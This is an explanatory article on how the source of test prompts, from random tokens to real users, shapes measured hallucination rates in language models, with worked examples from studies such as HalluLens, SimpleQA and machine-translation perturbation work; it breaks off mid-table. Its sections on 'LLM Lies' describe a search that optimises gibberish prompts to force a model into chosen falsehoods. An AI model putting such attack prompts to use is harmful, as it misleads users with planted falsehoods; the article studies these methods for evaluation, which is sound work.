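# Random and natural prompts in tests of hallucination in language models

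## What a hallucination test measures and where its prompts come from

In research on large language models, a hallucination is a fluent statement that the evidence does not support, such as a wrong birthday stated confidently, a summary that contradicts its article, or a description of a shop that does not exist. To measure how often a model hallucinates, researchers send it a set of prompts and count the hallucinations in its responses. The prompts may come from a program that draws random symbols, a program that misspells real text or makes up names, another language model, or members of the public typing into a chatbot. The count can vary greatly depending on the source.

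Language models read and write text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, such as words or parts of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K. A prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to respond, including instructions. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the response ends. The draw usually involves chance, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A single response is therefore a sample, and each prompt has its own probability of producing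 a hallucination.

### Which evidence counts

Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" means mostly because they check responses against different things. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a prompt that includes a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that a test has to specify what it treats as true, how much of that the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

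The term entered the field through machine translation, where it reportedly first meant a translation that became unrelated to its source after someone slightly altered the input sentence. The earliest definition therefore already included a way of making prompts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) then set out a distinction that became standard. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, while an extrinsic one adds something that the source can neither confirm nor refute. This distinction works well for summaries but badly for chatbots, because most questions come with no source text.

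Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, kept the two words and changed what the second one refers to. They also split off factual error as a separate problem. Their examples are:

- Intrinsic hallucination, judged against the prompt. The prompt contains a document which places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. That is true, and still a hallucination.
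- Extrinsic hallucination, judged against the training data. The user asks about Storyhouse, a bookstore in Hong Kong that does not exist, and the model describes its collection of novels.
- Factual error, judged against the world. A model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, after Paris has already hosted the next one. Bang and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination, because the training data support it.

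Researchers currently use both vocabularies. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the *HalluLens* scheme, whereas the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still defines "extrinsic" relative to the source text. If a summary adds an accurate background fact that is not in the article, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination under the survey's definition, but not under the *HalluLens* definition if the training data contain that fact. Many other studies check outputs against real-world facts and call every confident error a hallucination. The only definition broad enough to cover all these studies is a fluent statement unsupported by the evidence the study uses, so readers have to look up that evidence for each study.

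The *HalluLens* definition is also hard to apply in practice because outside testers rarely have a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by using questions drawn from Wikipedia, which they assume most models have seen, and made-up names, which no model should know.

### The rate as an average over prompts

An input generator is any procedure that produces the prompts of a test. Formally it is a probability distribution *G* over prompts: it gives some prompts a high chance of turning up, others a low one, and most no chance at all. Let *M* be the model, which for each prompt *x* defines a distribution over responses *y*, and let *h*(*x*, *y*) equal 1 if the response is a hallucination and 0 if it is not. The hallucination rate is then

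$$H(M,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big].$$

A hallucination test draws a prompt from the generator, draws a response from the model, and grades it. The quantity it measures is the average grade over endless repetitions, which a real test approximates with a finite sample. Kalai and colleagues use the same quantity in their theory under other names. They draw a prompt *c* from a prompt distribution *μ*, and define the error rate as the sum of *μ*(*c*) times the model's probability of response *r*, over all pairs (*c*, *r*) in which the response is an error.

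Nothing in the formula is a property of *M* alone. Figures collected by Bang and colleagues for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, show how much a model's hallucination rate depends on the test. GPT-4o contradicted the source in 1.5% of its summaries of news articles and got 45% of its attempted answers to Wikipedia questions wrong. It treated 19% of a set of invented businesses, events and products as real, and 66% of a set of names spliced together from real species and medicines. The wording of a question also matters, even when its subject stays the same. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that do not exist, models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what a concept means and in 16.2% when asked whether it exists.

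Suppose a model hallucinates on 2% of questions about familiar facts, 30% of questions about obscure facts, and 60% of questions about things that do not exist. Three testers measure its hallucination rate. The first uses a mix of questions like the one users send, the second uses a benchmark weighted towards hard questions, and the third asks only about things that do not exist.

| Kind of question | Model's rate | Share in user-like mix | Share in benchmark | Share in invented-entity test |
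|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 2% | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| Obscure facts | 30% | 9% | 50% | 0% |
| Invented things | 60% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Overall rate | | 5.1% | 21.8% | 60% |

The percentage for the user-like prompts is 0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.8 + 2.7 + 0.6 = 5.1. More than half of it comes from the 9% of questions about obscure facts. All three testers measured the same model correctly. Which figure matters depends on the target distribution, meaning the prompts the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. If those are the prompts users send, the relevant figure is 5.1%. A tester who has the separate rates for each kind of question can also calculate this figure from the benchmark results by reweighting them.

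The example's gap between familiar and obscure facts also exists in real models. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on hallucination for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a model that has completed only its first stage of training to hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. A generator that picks rarely mentioned subjects will therefore tend to find more errors.

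Collecting more prompts does not solve these problems, because it reduces only sampling error. With 1,000 independent prompts from the user-like mix, the standard error of the 5.1% is about 0.7 percentage points. Using 10,000 would cut it to about 0.2, but the benchmark would still give 21.8%.

### What the grading rule adds

The value of *h* depends on many decisions, starting with what to count. For an open-ended request such as a biography, Kalai and colleagues treat a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they grant that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. Other studies count individual claims. If every response in a test contains twenty claims and exactly one is false, the rate is 5% by claims and 100% by responses.

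The results also depend on the judge, the person or model that decides what is a hallucination. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a test of short factual questions, a prompted ChatGPT model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the dataset is wrong. Bang and colleagues put the accuracy of their own model judge at about 96% for whether an answer is correct. That is accurate enough for high hallucination rates, but a judge's errors distort low rates more, and realistic prompts tend to give low rates. In the invented example, a judge that mislabels 4% of responses in each direction would report 59.2% where the true rate is 60%, and 8.7% where the true rate is 5.1%.

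### Abstentions

An abstention is a response that declines to answer or says that the model does not know. Whether to count abstentions, and where, changes the rate more than most readers would guess. Take *N* questions, of which the model answers *C* correctly and *W* wrongly and abstains on the rest. At least three different fractions are in use:

- *W*/*N*, the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls this the hallucination rate.
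- *W*/(*C* + *W*), the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Bang and colleagues use this for their Wikipedia questions and report refusals separately.
- *W*/(*N* − *C*), the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, abstentions included. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of specialist knowledge, define the rate this way, with partly correct answers also in the denominator.

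The first fraction equals the second multiplied by coverage, the fraction (*C* + *W*)/*N* of questions that the model attempts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanies the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports SimpleQA results for two models from that year. These results are enough to calculate all three fractions. The last two rows are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

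| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, of attempted answers | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, of responses not correct | 33% | 99% |

The two models answer about the same share of questions correctly. o4-mini hallucinates almost three times as often as the other model when measured as a share of all questions, but 1.4 times as often when measured as a share of attempted answers. Similarly, in *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described the subject correctly in 38.8% of cases. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on under 3%.

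When only attempted answers count, the model's abstentions determine which questions are scored. In the SimpleQA comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini's 54% is an average over the 48% of questions it attempted, while o4-mini's 76% is an average over nearly all of them, so the two figures no longer refer to the same generator *G*. The fraction doesn't work at all for questions about invented things, where abstaining is the right response. No correct answer exists, so *C* is zero and any model that ever describes an invented thing scores 100%.

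The denominator matters in *AA-Omniscience* too, because Artificial Analysis, the evaluation company behind it, defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right. The rate is easy to misread as a share of all questions. On v1.1, a revised version launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (correct minus wrong) of 46, so it answers about 22% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 69%, because those wrong answers are counted against only the 32% of questions it does not get right.

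Instructions about abstaining are also part of the prompt. Jackson and colleagues tell each model beforehand to answer only if it is confident, and say that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues propose a more exact method, which announces a confidence threshold *t*, gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − 9(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds 0.9. Adding such an instruction to every question changes the generator as well as the scoring, and the measured rate may not hold for users who don't write such instructions.

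### From random tokens to real users

The generators in use run from pure chance to ordinary life:

- A random-token prompt is a string of tokens that a program has drawn independently from the model's vocabulary, without regard to meaning.
- An optimised prompt is the result of a search for tokens that make a chosen response likely, so it may look random without being a random sample of anything.
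- A perturbed prompt is a real prompt that a fixed rule has altered, for instance by a misspelling, an inserted word, a shuffled word order or a paraphrase.
- An invented-entity prompt is an ordinary question about a person, product, species or event that does not exist.
- A model-written prompt is one that a language model has composed, usually from a source document or an instruction.
- A natural prompt is one that a person wrote for their own purposes, with no test in mind.

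Questions about invented things and questions written by models are often natural-looking, meaning that they read as if a person had asked them, although they were made for a test. The natural wording of each prompt is little evidence that the mix of subjects matches what people ask about.

The generators also differ in what information they give the judge. The maker of a prompt about an invented entity knows in advance that the entity doesn't exist. A question written from a document comes with an answer, which is usually correct (Bang and colleagues found 97.2% of theirs correct in a checked subset). A user's message comes with no answer key, so someone has to find the evidence afterwards. A string of random tokens has no right answer, and the judge must first decide whether the response claims anything.

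### Errors that the model did not make

Where a prompt comes from is a separate question from where an error comes from. Some datasets contain false statements that people inserted by hand. For example, a dataset builder might take a correct paragraph about the first Moon landing, change 1969 to 1968, and ask a program to find the false sentence. Such a dataset can measure how many false sentences a detector catches and how many true ones it flags by mistake. Because the builder chooses how many paragraphs contain an error, it cannot measure how often any model would make such errors itself.

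Bang and colleagues likewise treat detection and evaluation as distinct tasks, but note that a detector can later serve as the judge in an evaluation. The distinction then matters in practice, because a detector that catches planted errors may do worse on errors that models make on their own. Datasets of real model output with human annotations are safer for checking a judge. In RAGTruth, one of the datasets in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, for example, annotators marked the hallucinated words in responses that models wrote from retrieved documents.

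Some tests instead plant a false statement in the prompt. FaithEval, a test of about 4,900 problems that Bang and colleagues include in *HalluLens*, asks the model questions about passages that lack the answer, contradict each other or conflict with common knowledge. The planted statement is part of the generator, but the model under test still writes the response, so the errors are its own. When a passage contradicted common knowledge, models often answered from common knowledge anyway, and the test counts these answers as errors even when they are true.

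## Random tokens, optimised gibberish and shuffled text

The simplest input generator, which makes random-token prompts, gives every token in the model's vocabulary the same chance and draws independently until the prompt reaches a length that the tester has chosen. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the prompt has $n$, every possible prompt has the same probability, $V^{-n}$. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a prompt of 20 tokens, that is

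$$50{,}000^{-20}=10^{-20\times 4.699}\approx 10^{-94}.$$

Any particular 20-token sentence therefore turns up about once in $10^{94}$ draws. The chance of drawing some sensible sentence is higher but still negligible. Even on the generous assumption that 100 different tokens could sensibly come next at every position, there would be $100^{20}=10^{40}$ sensible prompts, and a random draw would produce one of them with probability $10^{-54}$.

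A random-token prompt has no topic, so how often a subject appears in the training data doesn't matter. It has no grammar, and because a program produced it, there is no user intent behind it. It also has practically no chance of matching a published test question. If a model had trained on a billion such questions of 20 tokens each, a random prompt would match one of them with probability $10^{-85}$.

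Random-token prompts still contain words and recognisable parts of words, because many tokens are one or the other and the sampler draws every token with equal probability. The word "the" appears in about one 20-token prompt in 2,500, no more often than a fragment of computer code or a token that is very rare in the training data. These rare tokens can cause problems by themselves. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) cites earlier work in which "glitch tokens" led models to misunderstandings, refusals or irrelevant text. If one token in a thousand behaved like this, about 2% of 20-token prompts would contain at least one, and a tester could mistake its effect for the effect of meaninglessness.

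The generator also depends on the model's vocabulary. Another model may split the same string into different tokens, so a prompt drawn uniformly from one model's vocabulary may not be a uniform draw from another's. Chat software usually adds ordinary text around the prompt, such as markers for the user's turn and sometimes a page of instructions.

A language model's output still has structure when its input is random. In *The Randomness Floor*, Hryszko (2026) scored next-token probabilities on a scale from 0, where every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, to 1, where one token is certain. Three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters averaged 0.268 on strings of random characters and about 0.34 on meaningful text. Hryszko concludes that most of this structure comes from the model's weights rather than the prompt.

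There are reasons to put little weight on these numbers. Each score is an average over a response of about 500 tokens, so after the first few words the model is mostly continuing its own text. Within a response, the scores have an average standard deviation of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.46 for values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.3, so nearly all of them must lie close to 0 or 1. A score close to 0 means that the model gave almost every token in its vocabulary the same probability mid-text, which looks more like a recording fault than a property of language models. Even if the scores were recorded correctly, they measure how concentrated the model's probabilities are rather than whether its response is true, so a model that is certain to reply "I don't understand" would score high.

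### What counts as a hallucination when the prompt asks nothing

A string of random tokens has no right answer, so the judge has to go by what the response claims.

A response to a nonsense prompt may contain a false claim about the world. If a model responds by stating that Barry Diller founded Apple, that claim is false regardless of the prompt, so a judge only needs to check it against the facts.

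A model that claims to understand gibberish is a different case. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024), a study of optimised prompts, includes some replies to gibberish that failed to produce its intended output. LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from Meta, called one string a cryptic message and interpreted it. It explained another as code for putting an image in an email. Neither reply needs to say anything false about the world, but the prompts give little support for them, so they are closest to intrinsic hallucination in the *HalluLens* scheme. The second string did contain "html", so a judge would also have to decide how much interpretation the string supports.

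Models can also respond with harmless free text, such as a poem or more nonsense in the same style as the prompt. Models that have only been pretrained are especially likely to do this, because pretraining teaches them to continue a document. A test that counted a poem as a hallucination because nobody asked for it would be measuring relevance.

The choice of what counts as a hallucination can change the measured rate several times over. Suppose that, of 100 responses to random tokens, 60 say that the prompt makes no sense, 20 invent a meaning for it, 5 state a false fact and 15 are free text. The hallucination rate is 5% if only false facts count, 25% if invented meanings count too, and 40% if every response that doesn't admit confusion counts.

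### Optimised gibberish

The best-known claim that random tokens make language models hallucinate comes from *LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023). Its prompts start as random tokens, but a search then changes them until the model gives a particular false answer. The paper still describes them as nonsense "composed of random tokens".

Yao and colleagues began with common-sense questions, such as who won the 2020 US presidential election, and collected correct answers, which people checked. They then made each answer false by swapping its subject, predicate or object, so that Donald Trump became the winner. Call this false sentence $\tilde y$. The search looks for the prompt

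$$\tilde x=\arg\max_{x}\;\log p(\tilde y\mid x),$$

which is the prompt that makes the chosen falsehood most likely. In one version the search starts from the real question and may replace only some of its tokens. In the other it starts from 20 random tokens, and the result need not mean anything. An attempt succeeds if human judges decide that the response means the same as the falsehood.

| Starting point of the search | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
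|---|---|---|
| Real question | 92.31% (24 of 26) | 53.85% (14 of 26) |
| 20 random tokens | 80.77% (21 of 26) | 30.77% (8 of 26) |

The paper gives only percentages. They are all consistent with a set of 26 questions, and the appendix lists 14 and 8 cases for LLaMA2, which match its percentages if there were 26 questions. With so few questions, the uncertainty is large. Even if they were a random sample of a wider set, a 95% interval around 8 out of 26 would run from about 17% to 50%.

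The appendix also gives reason to doubt some of the judges' decisions. Two of the 14 LLaMA2 replies to altered questions name Napoleon as the 16th US president but immediately add that he never held the office. In a third, the supposed falsehood is that the new millennium began in 2001, which is correct by strict reckoning. If all 14 listed cases counted as successes, leaving out these three would reduce the success rate from 54% to 42%.

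The larger problem is reading any of these figures as a hallucination rate on random prompts. A rate is an average, whereas the search looks for a maximum, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that one in $10^{30}$ of all 20-token prompts led a model to name Barry Diller as Apple's founder. A tester who had drawn a billion random prompts every second since the Big Bang would have drawn about $4\times10^{26}$ and would probably never have seen this answer. There would still be $10^{64}$ such prompts, and a search that moves towards them might find one quickly.

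Yao and colleagues report one observation of the unoptimised starting point. When they followed a single search from beginning to end, the model responded to the initial random tokens with confusion and gave the false answer only after the search had made its replacements, one of which changed "cabe" to "Barry". Many of the finished prompts look like gibberish to a person but contain similar hints of the topic, which the search added. The prompt that produced the Trump answer includes "Elect", "American", "party" and "result", and the one that made Napoleon president includes "Napoleon".

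The success rate on LLaMA2 also rose with the length of the string, from 23.08% with 10 tokens to 30.77% with 20 and 65.38% with 30. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of positions that the search can change, so the figures do not show how the model treats longer random strings.

Optimised prompts resemble random ones by some measures. Cherepanova and Zou found that optimised and random prompts were about equally hard for LLaMA2-7B to predict (average perplexity scores of 11.73 and 11.56, against 4.10 for natural prompts). Optimised prompts were slightly more ordered, with an entropy of 13.08 for each token given the previous one, against 13.35 for random and 12.06 for natural prompts. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the optimised prompts that had worked.

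### Does the theorem cover real prompts?

Yao and colleagues support their experiment with a theorem, from which they conclude that "we could get any rational or irrational response from LLMs" by altering the input. It concerns the attention block, the part of a model that mixes information between positions. Inside the model each token is a list of numbers, its embedding $e$. The block multiplies the embeddings by a matrix $W_V$ and outputs a weighted average of the results, with weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. The proof shifts every input embedding $e_{x_j}$ by $\delta_j=e_t-e_{x_j}$, where $t$ is the token whose vector the attacker wants:

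$$\sum_j A_{ij}W_V(e_{x_j}+\delta_j)=\sum_j A_{ij}W_Ve_t=W_Ve_t.$$

The algebra is right, but it is far from enough to support the conclusion. The shift replaces the whole prompt with copies of a single token, so averaging their vectors gives that token's vector. The attacker therefore gets one token's vector at the output of one block, while a working model has many blocks with other operations between them and responds with a sequence of tokens.

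The proof also covers only outputs that match some token. To reach others, an attacker would generally need embeddings that lie between those of real tokens, which nobody can type into a chat window. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the token space is discrete, which is why they use a search. In their supporting experiment, they also adjusted the embeddings directly to make Vicuna-7B produce 99.86% of the tokens in its vocabulary.

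The general claim that every response has a prompt that produces it is false for typed prompts of a fixed length. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each prompt leads to exactly one response. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens and about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so almost none of those responses can have a prompt that produces them. There might still be a prompt for every short, plausible falsehood, but only experiments can settle that. The search produced 21 of its 26 targets on one model and 8 of 26 on the other. When Cherepanova and Zou used random strings as targets, a similar search succeeded less than 3% of the time.

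Even a valid theorem about typed prompts would prove only that a bad prompt exists, not how often random sampling or a user would produce one.

### Noise and shuffled text

Shuffling is a milder way to remove meaning from text. A program cuts a real passage into blocks of a fixed number of words and puts the blocks in random order, which keeps all the words and most of the topic. Shuffling single words destroys the grammar, while shuffling 30-word blocks leaves many sentences whole. Misspellings and other small edits to real text preserve far more of the meaning.

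In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) use shuffled input and pure noise to argue that transformers, the type of model that includes most language models, impose meaning on input that lacks it and hallucinate as a result. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of features from a large dictionary. People can often label these features, for example as "furry dogs" or "snow".

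Suresh and colleagues tested pure noise only on a vision model. They fed 1.3 million images of random pixels to CLIP, which matches pictures with text labels, and trained an autoencoder on the internal states at each layer. They then used 50,000 real photographs to see what each of the autoencoder's features responded to. Many responded to one recognisable kind of thing, such as elephants or cat faces. Turning up some of these features could also change CLIP's label for an unrelated picture.

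This is decent evidence that noise moves the model along directions that also carry meaning for real pictures. A comparison with randomly chosen directions would show how surprising that is. Two training runs of the autoencoder with different random starting points shared 35% of their features in the first three layers but only 14% in layers 5 and 6. Suresh and colleagues interpret the dip as a sign that the model explores many concepts in its middle layers, though an unstable autoencoder could also produce it. CLIP writes no text, so the noise could not lead to a statement that a judge could call a hallucination.

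The language experiment measured how many features were active on average in Pythia-160m, a small text model, as the text was shuffled in smaller and smaller pieces.

| Text given to Pythia-160m | Active features at layer 9 |
|---|---|
| Original order | 67.55 |
| 30-word blocks shuffled | 71.42 |
| 10-word blocks shuffled | 80.23 |
| 6-word blocks shuffled | 91.48 |
| 2-word blocks shuffled | 130.36 |
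| Single words shuffled | 149.03 |

Shuffling single words adds about 81 features, more than doubling the count, but changes almost nothing at layers 2 and 3. Suresh and colleagues interpret the increase as the model using more concepts when its input makes less sense. A more mundane explanation is that the autoencoder learned its dictionary from text in normal order, so shuffled text may put the model into states that the dictionary describes badly and needs more entries to cover.

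Only the last experiment measured hallucination. In it, a third model, Gemma 2B-IT (a small chat model from Google), summarised 1,006 ordinary, unshuffled articles. A separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (hallucinated). Suresh and colleagues then tried to predict the score from the features that the article activated in Gemma before it began writing the summary. Features from the best layer accounted for about 27% of the variation in scores on articles held out from the fitting (R² = 0.271). Predictions of whether a summary would score above or below the median were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

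Suresh and colleagues also switched off the ten features most important to the prediction. Among the 252 summaries with the worst scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This may be a causal effect, but because these summaries were chosen for their bad scores, some improvement was likely after almost any change. Switching off ten random features for the same articles would show how much improvement to expect from that selection alone, but they report no such comparison. Some summaries may also have improved by saying less. In one example, the original summary invented a completion date for a review of care for older people in Wales, while the new one only said what the passage was about.

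The experiments found that shuffled text activates more features in Pythia, and that particular features predict unfaithful summaries of normal articles in Gemma. The claim that shuffling makes a language model hallucinate more is inferred from these two results. The inference is weaker than it looks because the Gemma prediction uses which features are active and how strongly, while the Pythia result concerns how many are active. The researchers measured errors on shuffled inputs only in CLIP, which mislabelled pictures more often when they were scrambled.

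Testing the missing link directly would mean giving Gemma shuffled articles to summarise, but those summaries would be hard for the judge to assess. If the words of "the dog bit the man" are shuffled, the text no longer shows who bit whom. A summary saying that the man bit the dog would contradict the original article but not the shuffled prompt.

### Plain gibberish and current chat models

No published study seems to count how often current chat models ask for clarification, abstain or invent a meaning when they receive unoptimised gibberish. Cherepanova and Zou say that models typically respond to a completely random string by saying that the question makes no sense, but they give no rate, and their models date from 2023. Vicuna also asked for more context in response to two of the failed prompts in *LLM Lies*, although those prompts had already been through the search.

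*Spurious Prompts* (2026) uses system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, in which 65% to 80% of the tokens are gibberish. But a language model writes these prompts to specification, and each must tell the assistant to answer the user's question, so the assistant still receives a real question.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for bad prompts while keeping track of how common they are. A program draws a short list of random numbers, and a fixed formula converts it into points in a helper model's embedding space. The token nearest each point goes into the prompt. The tokens are neither uniform nor independent, since they all come from the same list, but every prompt has a definite probability.

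To reach rare behaviour, the program keeps the most extreme cases in its sample, generates variations that are at least as extreme, and repeats. At each stage it records the share it kept. If it keeps 10% at three successive stages, and 40% of the final group exceeds the tester's threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.4=0.0004$. The search behind *LLM Lies* does not record these shares, so we cannot calculate a probability from its successes.

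Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for excessively long and repetitive responses, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for excessively long ones. They did not check whether the responses were true. The method could in principle work with a hallucination score if a judge could grade severity reliably. The resulting probability would still apply only to prompts from the generator used, and they warn against reading their estimates as rates in everyday use.

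A basic test of plain gibberish would be much simpler. With 1,000 random prompts, the standard error of any rate would be at most 1.6 percentage points. Deciding what the right response is would be harder. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026), which deals with ambiguous questions, asks models to choose between answering, clarifying and abstaining. One of its instructions reserves abstention for clear questions that the model can't answer because it lacks the knowledge, so the model would have to respond to gibberish by asking for clarification. Under another, the model should abstain if it cannot answer reliably under any plausible reading, and random tokens have no plausible reading. The same sensible reply could therefore fall into different categories, so a tester would need to settle the rule before counting.

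## Small changes to real inputs

Unlike a string of random tokens, a misspelt sentence still has a correct translation, and a misspelt question still has a correct answer. A tester can therefore give a model each input twice, once in its original form and once with a small random change, and compare the responses. The two versions have the same topic, almost the same length, and the same difficulty apart from the change, so if the model does worse on the altered versions on average, the change is the reason.

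Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, describe a hallucination that appeared after a few letters were deleted from the input. A model had correctly translated into Chinese an English sentence saying that Republicans Abroad were not running a similar election. A program then deleted letters so that the sentence began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election". The new translation said that administrators may keep or delete any comments under their jurisdiction. The difficulty of the subject can't explain the error, because the model had translated the original sentence correctly. But this example doesn't show how often people drop letters like this, or how often the model hallucinates on correctly spelt text.

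If $x'$ is the altered version of $x$ and $y'$ is the response to it, the effect of the change on the hallucination rate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(x',y')-h(x,y)\big]=P(\text{only the altered version fails})-P(\text{only the original fails}).$$

Comparing the original and changed versions of the same inputs is precise because inputs that fail in both versions, or in neither, cancel out. Suppose a model hallucinates on 50 of 1,000 sentences, and changing the sentences adds 12 hallucinations and removes 4. The effect is an increase of 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. With two separate sets of 1,000 sentences and the same rates, the standard error would be 1.0, and the effect would be too small to distinguish from chance.

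The design only works if the change is random and leaves the meaning intact. The changes to the questions in *LLM Lies* aren't random, because a search selected them for their effect, and the word shuffling in *From Noise to Narrative* doesn't preserve the meaning.

### Why translation researchers altered their text

Machine translation researchers used this design first. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, which later work usually cites under the name of a co-author, Katherine Lee, described translations "completely untethered from the source material" and a simple search that finds them. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used a version of that search with these steps:

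1. Translate a sentence and compare the result with a human translation. Continue only if they are similar enough.
2. Put a common word at the start of the sentence and translate it again.
3. Record a hallucination if the new translation has almost nothing in common with the first.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other words.

The comparisons use versions of BLEU, a score for how many words and short phrases two translations share.

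Raunak and colleagues called these cases hallucinations under perturbation, and separated them from natural hallucinations, where the model translates an unaltered sentence very badly. A natural hallucination can be fluent but detached from the source, or repeat a phrase over and over. In one of their examples, a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections came out as "blood alone moves the wheel of history". "Natural" here means only that nobody altered the input. The sentences came from collections of translated text, so they are not natural prompts in the sense of text typed by a user.

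Researchers altered their inputs mainly because natural cases were so rare. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) treats a hallucination rate of 0.02% as consistent with earlier reports. At that rate, collecting 2,200 hallucinations would take about 11 million sentences. Xu and colleagues collected 2,200 by altering 50,000 sentences. Misspelling produced 623, capitalising the first letters of random words (title-casing) produced 270, and inserting a token at the start produced 1,307. These counts do not give a hallucination rate for new text, because the sentences came from the model's own training data and only those with a good original translation could count.

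Xu and colleagues instead used the pairs to find out what happens inside the model when it hallucinates. They measured how much each source word contributed to each word of the output. In the hallucinated translations, the contributions came mostly from a few source words and barely changed as the output went on. A detector based on these patterns did better than the alternatives they tried at finding natural hallucinations that people had labelled. This is good evidence that altered and unaltered inputs lead to similar failures, though it doesn't show how common either kind is.

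Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, refused to use altered inputs because they considered them attacks that push the model into extreme cases. To get enough natural hallucinations, they gave other kinds of text to a model trained on news. They flagged 8% of sentences from TED talks, 6% from legal texts and 43% from computing texts. Their rule required a translation to share almost no words with the human one, so it probably also caught some correct translations that used different words, especially short ones. Even so, the figures suggest that natural hallucinations are much more common when the text differs from the training data.

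The effect of a small change also depends on the sentence. Raunak and colleagues estimated how strongly a model had memorised each of its training sentences by comparing models that had trained on the sentence with models that had not. They then inserted 30 words, one at a time, into each of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others. At least one word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only 1 of the others.

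The 51% is the chance that a sentence fails at least once in 30 attempts. Across all attempts, the memorised sentences failed 431 times out of at most 3,000, or about 14%, and the others failed once. The contrast also depends on how Raunak and colleagues scored memorisation. When they counted only exact matches with the human translation, the contrast shrank to 8 failing sentences against 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

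### Below 0.3% and above 10%

Guerreiro and colleagues measured both kinds of hallucination in three sizes of M2M-100, a family of open models that translate between 100 languages. They also tested SMaLL100, a small model derived from the largest of these, and the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023.

They altered English Wikipedia sentences and had the models translate both the original and altered versions into 31 languages. To alter a sentence, they changed characters with a probability of 0.01, capitalised words with a probability of 0.1, or inserted a common token or punctuation mark at the start. To detect hallucinations, they first selected the sentences whose originals every model translated adequately (above 9 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that is fairer to languages with little data), and kept the best-translated 20% of these. They then counted the translation of an altered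 sentence as a hallucination if it scored below 3.

The test for natural hallucinations covered translation in both directions between English and 32 other languages. The table compares average hallucination rates, grouped by how much training data exists for each language. The test excluded ChatGPT because one of the detectors needs access to the model's internals.

| Model | Little data: altered | Little data: natural | Medium: altered | Medium: natural | Much data: altered | Much data: natural |
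|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 (330M parameters) | 0.213% | 2.35% | 0.009% | 0.055% | 0.017% | 0.005% |
| M2M-100 (418M) | 0.261% | 15.20% | 0.140% | 0.254% | 0% | 0.025% |
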